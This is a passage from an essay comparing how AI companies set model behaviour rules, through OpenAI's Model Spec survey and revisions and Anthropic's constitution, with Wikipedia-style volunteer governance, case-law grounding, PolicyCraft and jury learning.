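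OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. One that it approved concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, gives the old and new wording. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. The new text allows content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns. The revision mainly clarified the existing rule.

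OpenAI turned down two things that many participants wanted. It refused to allow political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also turned down erotica for consenting adults, which it had already said it favoured in principle, because it wanted to do more research and build safeguards first.

The best defence of the refusals is that a person ranking four answers can't see what happens when a million people make the same request. Participants judged each prompt separately and were not asked, for example, to weigh erotica against the protection of children. But OpenAI designed the exercise this way. If participants needed to know about mass persuasion to give a useful opinion, the researchers could have told them about it and asked again. The researchers also didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether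 the people whose rankings prompted an amendment would have recognised their views in it.

OpenAI measured how well public opinion matched its Model Spec, whereas the 2023 experiment measured how a model's behaviour changed. OpenAI also published the responses, so other researchers can test whether a different reading of the Spec gives a different result.

### Who writes the rules in 2026

Anthropic still decides what Claude's constitution contains. The version it published in January 2026 is a long explanation of the character and judgement it wants Claude to have, written mainly by Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company. Anthropic took comments from outside experts and from Claude models but did not put the text to a public vote.

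The people who write the Model Spec all work at OpenAI. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can comment or propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI was pleasantly surprised that "real consensus is often possible" once people write down the trade-offs precisely. However, the people reaching that consensus share an employer, and outsiders can't outvote them.

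On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly face situations their instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises minimising harm as keeping to firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the bounds set by both.

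Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also asked the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. This exercise is newer and more open than the survey, since anyone can answer and they respond to the actual text. It is also less representative, because most people who write in will already follow the subject.

Outsiders can check what OpenAI changes in its Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with the previous one line by line. He found the ranking of whose instructions prevail essentially unchanged, but OpenAI had moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level to one that users can override. It had also dropped sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious" as matters of style, which he thought was a mistake. On Wikipedia he could have undone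 the edit or started a discussion, but with the Model Spec he could only write about it.

Mowshowitz also contrasted OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A critic of the rules can point to the sentence that allows political persuasion and propose another. A description of good character is harder to dispute, because most readers will agree with it but differ over what a good character would do in a particular case. OpenAI made a similar argument for detailed rules, writing that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to debate. The best reply is that detailed rules don't cover every case, as the glibc developers would have found if they had drawn up a list of forbidden jokes, and a model needs judgement for the rest.

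### Deciding from past cases

In a country with case law, a judge who finds a statute unclear looks at how courts decided similar cases. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tried this with online comments. Amy Zhang had earlier studied why requests for comment on Wikipedia go stale.

In their method, software first finds the 15 past cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new one. A person or a language model then marks each case as a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision, and as not applicable otherwise. The software adopts the most common decision among the precedents. If there is a tie, it follows the closest precedent, and if there are no precedents, it follows the closest of the 15 cases.

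One comment in the study invited readers to join a chat server for a game based on the Japanese series *Hunter x Hunter*. A participant working from written rules would look for a rule against advertising and decide whether an invitation to a free game counts. Under case law grounding, the participant sees 15 earlier comments with the moderators' decisions and marks the similar ones. Suppose the participant marks five. Moderators removed three, all invitations to unconnected servers, and kept two that directed members to a server the community used. Because moderators removed most of the five, the method removes the new comment. If the participant decides that one of the removed comments was a scam and unmarks it, the count is tied at two each, and the new comment gets the same decision as the most similar of the four.

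Nobody has to say whether the invitation is advertising or harmful. People instead judge which cases are alike, and they can disagree about that too. A developer who thought the glibc joke could hurt readers would have compared it with other jokes about medical trauma, and Stallman would have compared it with other satire of censorship.

Chen and Zhang tested the method with 35 people from three Reddit communities, who decided whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 paid survey participants, who rated posts for toxicity from 1 to 5. The survey participants came from two groups, one that had been targeted by toxic posts and one that had often seen them but never been targeted. Participants used written rules for half the work and past cases for the rest. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it matched what the subreddit's moderators had done or, for toxicity, the average rating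 from an earlier sample of similar people.

| Group | Gain over written rules, people | Gain over written rules, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, seen but not targeted | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| r/Games | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 points, not significant | 10.6 points, not significant |

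In four groups out of five, verdicts were significantly better when the software derived them from past cases a participant had chosen as precedents than when they were based on written rules. Participants also gave their own verdict after looking at the cases, without having to follow them. In those four groups, these verdicts were not significantly better than the ones based on written rules. So the participants recognised which earlier cases were similar, but often departed from them when they gave their own verdict.

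r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour in a quarrel, showed the opposite pattern. Seeing past cases as mere examples raised accuracy by a significant 20 points, while binding people to them achieved almost nothing. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community tolerates ambiguous posts, so there was less to gain from pinning down the line.

The Reddit results rest on very few comments. Participants judged them in batches of ten, with three batches for r/AmItheAsshole, two for r/Games and one for r/Coronavirus. If three people judged each comment, as the researchers intended, the 23.3-point gain for r/Coronavirus is seven more correct decisions out of 30. The toxicity results and the language model's gains point the same way, which makes the overall finding more believable than any one of the Reddit figures.

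The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, an older language model that could not process all 15 past cases at once, so they gave it one at a time. This meant they could not test whether it would do as well with precedents it was free to ignore. Current models can process far more text, so that test is now possible. The gains are still relevant to the Reddit study by Alipour and colleagues, in which language models given a community's rules but not its earlier decisions barely beat guessing on disputed cases.

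The larger problem is that the method treats what moderators have done as correct, including their mistakes and prejudices. If moderators had routinely removed jokes by one group and kept similar jokes by another, following precedent would score well. This version also has no step for overruling an old decision, as a court can, so a community that has changed its mind would need to clear out its old cases first. Wikimedia's coordinating committee avoids this by counting earlier rulings only as far as they are still relevant.

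The Model Spec already contains something like precedents in its short example exchanges. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the approved answer provides it without a lecture. OpenAI compares the document to both a constitution and case law, arguing that no constitution can foresee every case. However, OpenAI's staff select or write the examples, which usually illustrate a decision the company has already made. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October update was that many of the new examples have answers that would follow from several principles anyway. Such examples can't show which principle should take priority when two conflict.

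### Arguing over cases to improve a rule

Precedents can also help people rewrite the rules. Kuo and colleagues built PolicyCraft, a system that lets a group discuss written policies and specific cases side by side. They first interviewed six people who had organised this kind of work, including a senior moderator from Wikipedia and another from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

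An organiser enters a few draft policies and cases. Members vote on whether each case should be allowed, whatever the current policy says, and discuss the case. They can then criticise a policy, edit it or propose another. Suppose a course bans students from using AI to write essays, and someone adds the case of a student who has a chatbot correct the grammar in a finished essay. If nearly everyone would allow this, the members agree and the policy is badly worded. If they are split, rewording the policy won't help until they have argued about the case itself.

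Gallie's test for a shared concept is whether people can name a clear example they all accept. It would have helped on the glibc mailing list, where participants argued about principles for weeks but rarely asked one another which other passages they would remove.

Students in two university courses used PolicyCraft to write rules on AI in their coursework. Compared with students whose software did not prompt them to draw on cases, they reached more agreement, supported their policies more strongly and found it easier to understand one another's views. The courses adopted the policies after students and instructors had refined them, making this the only exercise described here in which the people subject to the rules wrote them and then saw them take effect. The setting was unusually easy, because the students knew one another, shared a purpose and would finish the course within months.

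### Choosing whose judgement to follow

Jury learning is a method for choosing whose views a model should copy when people disagree. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced it in *Jury Learning* (2022), and Gordon later worked on OpenAI's survey. Software that detects toxic comments usually learns from thousands of people's ratings, and where they disagree, it treats the majority's answer as correct. A group that is often the target of abuse but makes up a tenth of the raters will nearly always be outvoted.

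In jury learning, software learns to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. The designer then specifies a jury, for example 12 people of whom six are women and four are Black. The software draws raters who match it, predicts their verdicts and combines them. It repeats this with different members so that the result does not depend on one draw. The designer can see how the verdict would change with another jury.

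Gordon's team asked people with experience of moderation to choose the members of juries that would judge whether comments were harmful. These juries classified 14 per cent of the comments differently from the majority view.

Unlike majority voting, the method makes designers state openly whose judgement they are using. But designers still choose the jury, and can pick one that will give the answer the company wants. The jurors' votes are predicted from ratings that people gave for some other purpose. Those people don't know their ratings are being used this way and can't withdraw. The simulated jurors also don't hear each other's reasons, whereas Weibo's jurors could at least write down why they voted as they did.

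### How the exercises differ from volunteer communities

| | Volunteer communities | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing membership | Members return for the next dispute | Ended with the vote | Ended with the rankings |
| Right to contest a decision | Deletion review, requests for comment, appeals | None for participants | Feedback, with no duty to act on it |
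| Public record | Arguments usually public, conduct cases often private | Statements, votes and final list | Responses public, internal review private |
| Reversal | Members can reopen most decisions | Anthropic decides | OpenAI decides |
| Exit | Members stop working, or copy the project | Stop using the product | Stop using the product |

Membership matters most, because the other protections depend on it. Badlydrawnjeff lost most of his arguments on Wikipedia, but he stayed for the next one, knew the earlier cases and could make the committee look at the pattern. A survey participant who notices that OpenAI has refused the thing she cared about has no colleagues to raise it with, and no reason to learn the rules, since nobody will ask her again. People who are asked only once do, however, have no faction to defend. Sampling also reaches people who would never spend an evening on a talk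 page, whereas Wikipedia's debates are decided by whoever turns up.

In some respects, the public-input exercises kept better records than the volunteer communities. Collective Constitutional AI let outsiders see the votes behind each statement, a level of detail that an accused NixOS contributor did not get. OpenAI published what participants wanted and a short reason for each proposal it rejected, but not who in the company argued for what. The Arbitration Committee, by contrast, publishes how many of its members supported each principle.

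Leaving also gives the public less leverage than it gives volunteers, who take their labour with them. Kuo and colleagues cite the volunteer moderators of Stack Overflow, who went on strike over a policy on AI-generated content that the company had introduced without consulting them. Survey participants have finished their work by the time they learn the result. Customers can switch to another company's model, but that company will have written its rules. OpenAI lets anyone copy and adapt the text of the Model Spec, but the text is of little use without the model. Someone who dislikes the behaviour of an openly released model such as BLOOM can retrain a copy, within the limits of its licence, if they have the skill and the computers.

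### Where the comparison breaks down

A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate a share of the population to within about three percentage points, however large the population is. But when answers differ between countries, each country needs a large enough sample of its own. About a third of OpenAI's participants were in the United States, which left roughly 670 for the other 18 countries, or 37 each if they were evenly spread. A random sample of 37 has a margin of error of about 16 points. Participants also had to read English, so those from Kenya or Chile were not a random sample of their country's population.

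The bigger difference afterwards is that everyone who objects to a Wikipedia article is looking at the same text, while a model gives slightly different answers in private conversations. A mistaken view of harm can therefore recur thousands of times without any two people noticing that they have had the same experience. No group of volunteers could read all of these answers. OpenAI needed so many response rankings to test its proposals that it used a model to apply the Spec. It recognised that this could make the process less legitimate, because people find automated steps harder to understand.

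Wikipedia also divides the work among language editions, while a model's starting behaviour is the same for a very large number of people. OpenAI's answer is to let users change many of the defaults, and it has suggested offering several sets of defaults that reflect different values. This works for tone or political balance, but it can't work where one person's choice harms somebody else.

The second difference is that companies control their models. The Wikimedia Foundation refused to overrule volunteers on the Anti-Defamation League because it does not decide content. OpenAI and Anthropic decide everything about their models that the law leaves open, and neither promised in advance to adopt what participants wanted. The argument for keeping this control is that a company answers for its product in court and in the press, and can't hand that responsibility to a sample of the public who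 will never hear of the consequences. But Meta also answers for Facebook, and it has still bound itself to follow its Oversight Board's decisions on particular posts. An AI company could make a similar promise about a few rules.

The public has the least influence on the hard rules, which would be the most important ones to consult it about. OpenAI stated that the higher a rule ranks, the less likely it is to change. The top-ranked limits concern harms so serious that no user may override them. Public input therefore affects manners more than the boundaries of harm. There is a reasonable case for this, since a popular vote could permit help with a weapon, but it leaves the company's own staff to define serious harm.

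The third difference concerns people who are affected by the model but do not use it. OpenAI's participants ranked answers as the person asking would see them. When many of them wanted political messages tailored to individuals, they were speaking as possible senders, and the voters who would receive those messages were not part of any conversation they saw. OpenAI's veto protected those voters better than the public's preferences did, much as Wikipedia's living-persons policy protects the people in its articles.

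It did so only because OpenAI happened to think of them. John Seigenthaler could at least find the false Wikipedia article about him, and later rules let anyone remove such a claim at once. Someone a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may never find out, because the accusation appears only on another person's screen. If they do find out, they have to ask the company for a correction, and others can't see the request on a public page.

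With jury learning, a company could deliberately give jury seats to people who have been targets of abuse, whether or not they use its product. Chen and Zhang found that such people can be recruited and that their judgements can guide decisions. They also looked for people who had neither seen toxic posts nor been the target of any, but could not find enough to include.
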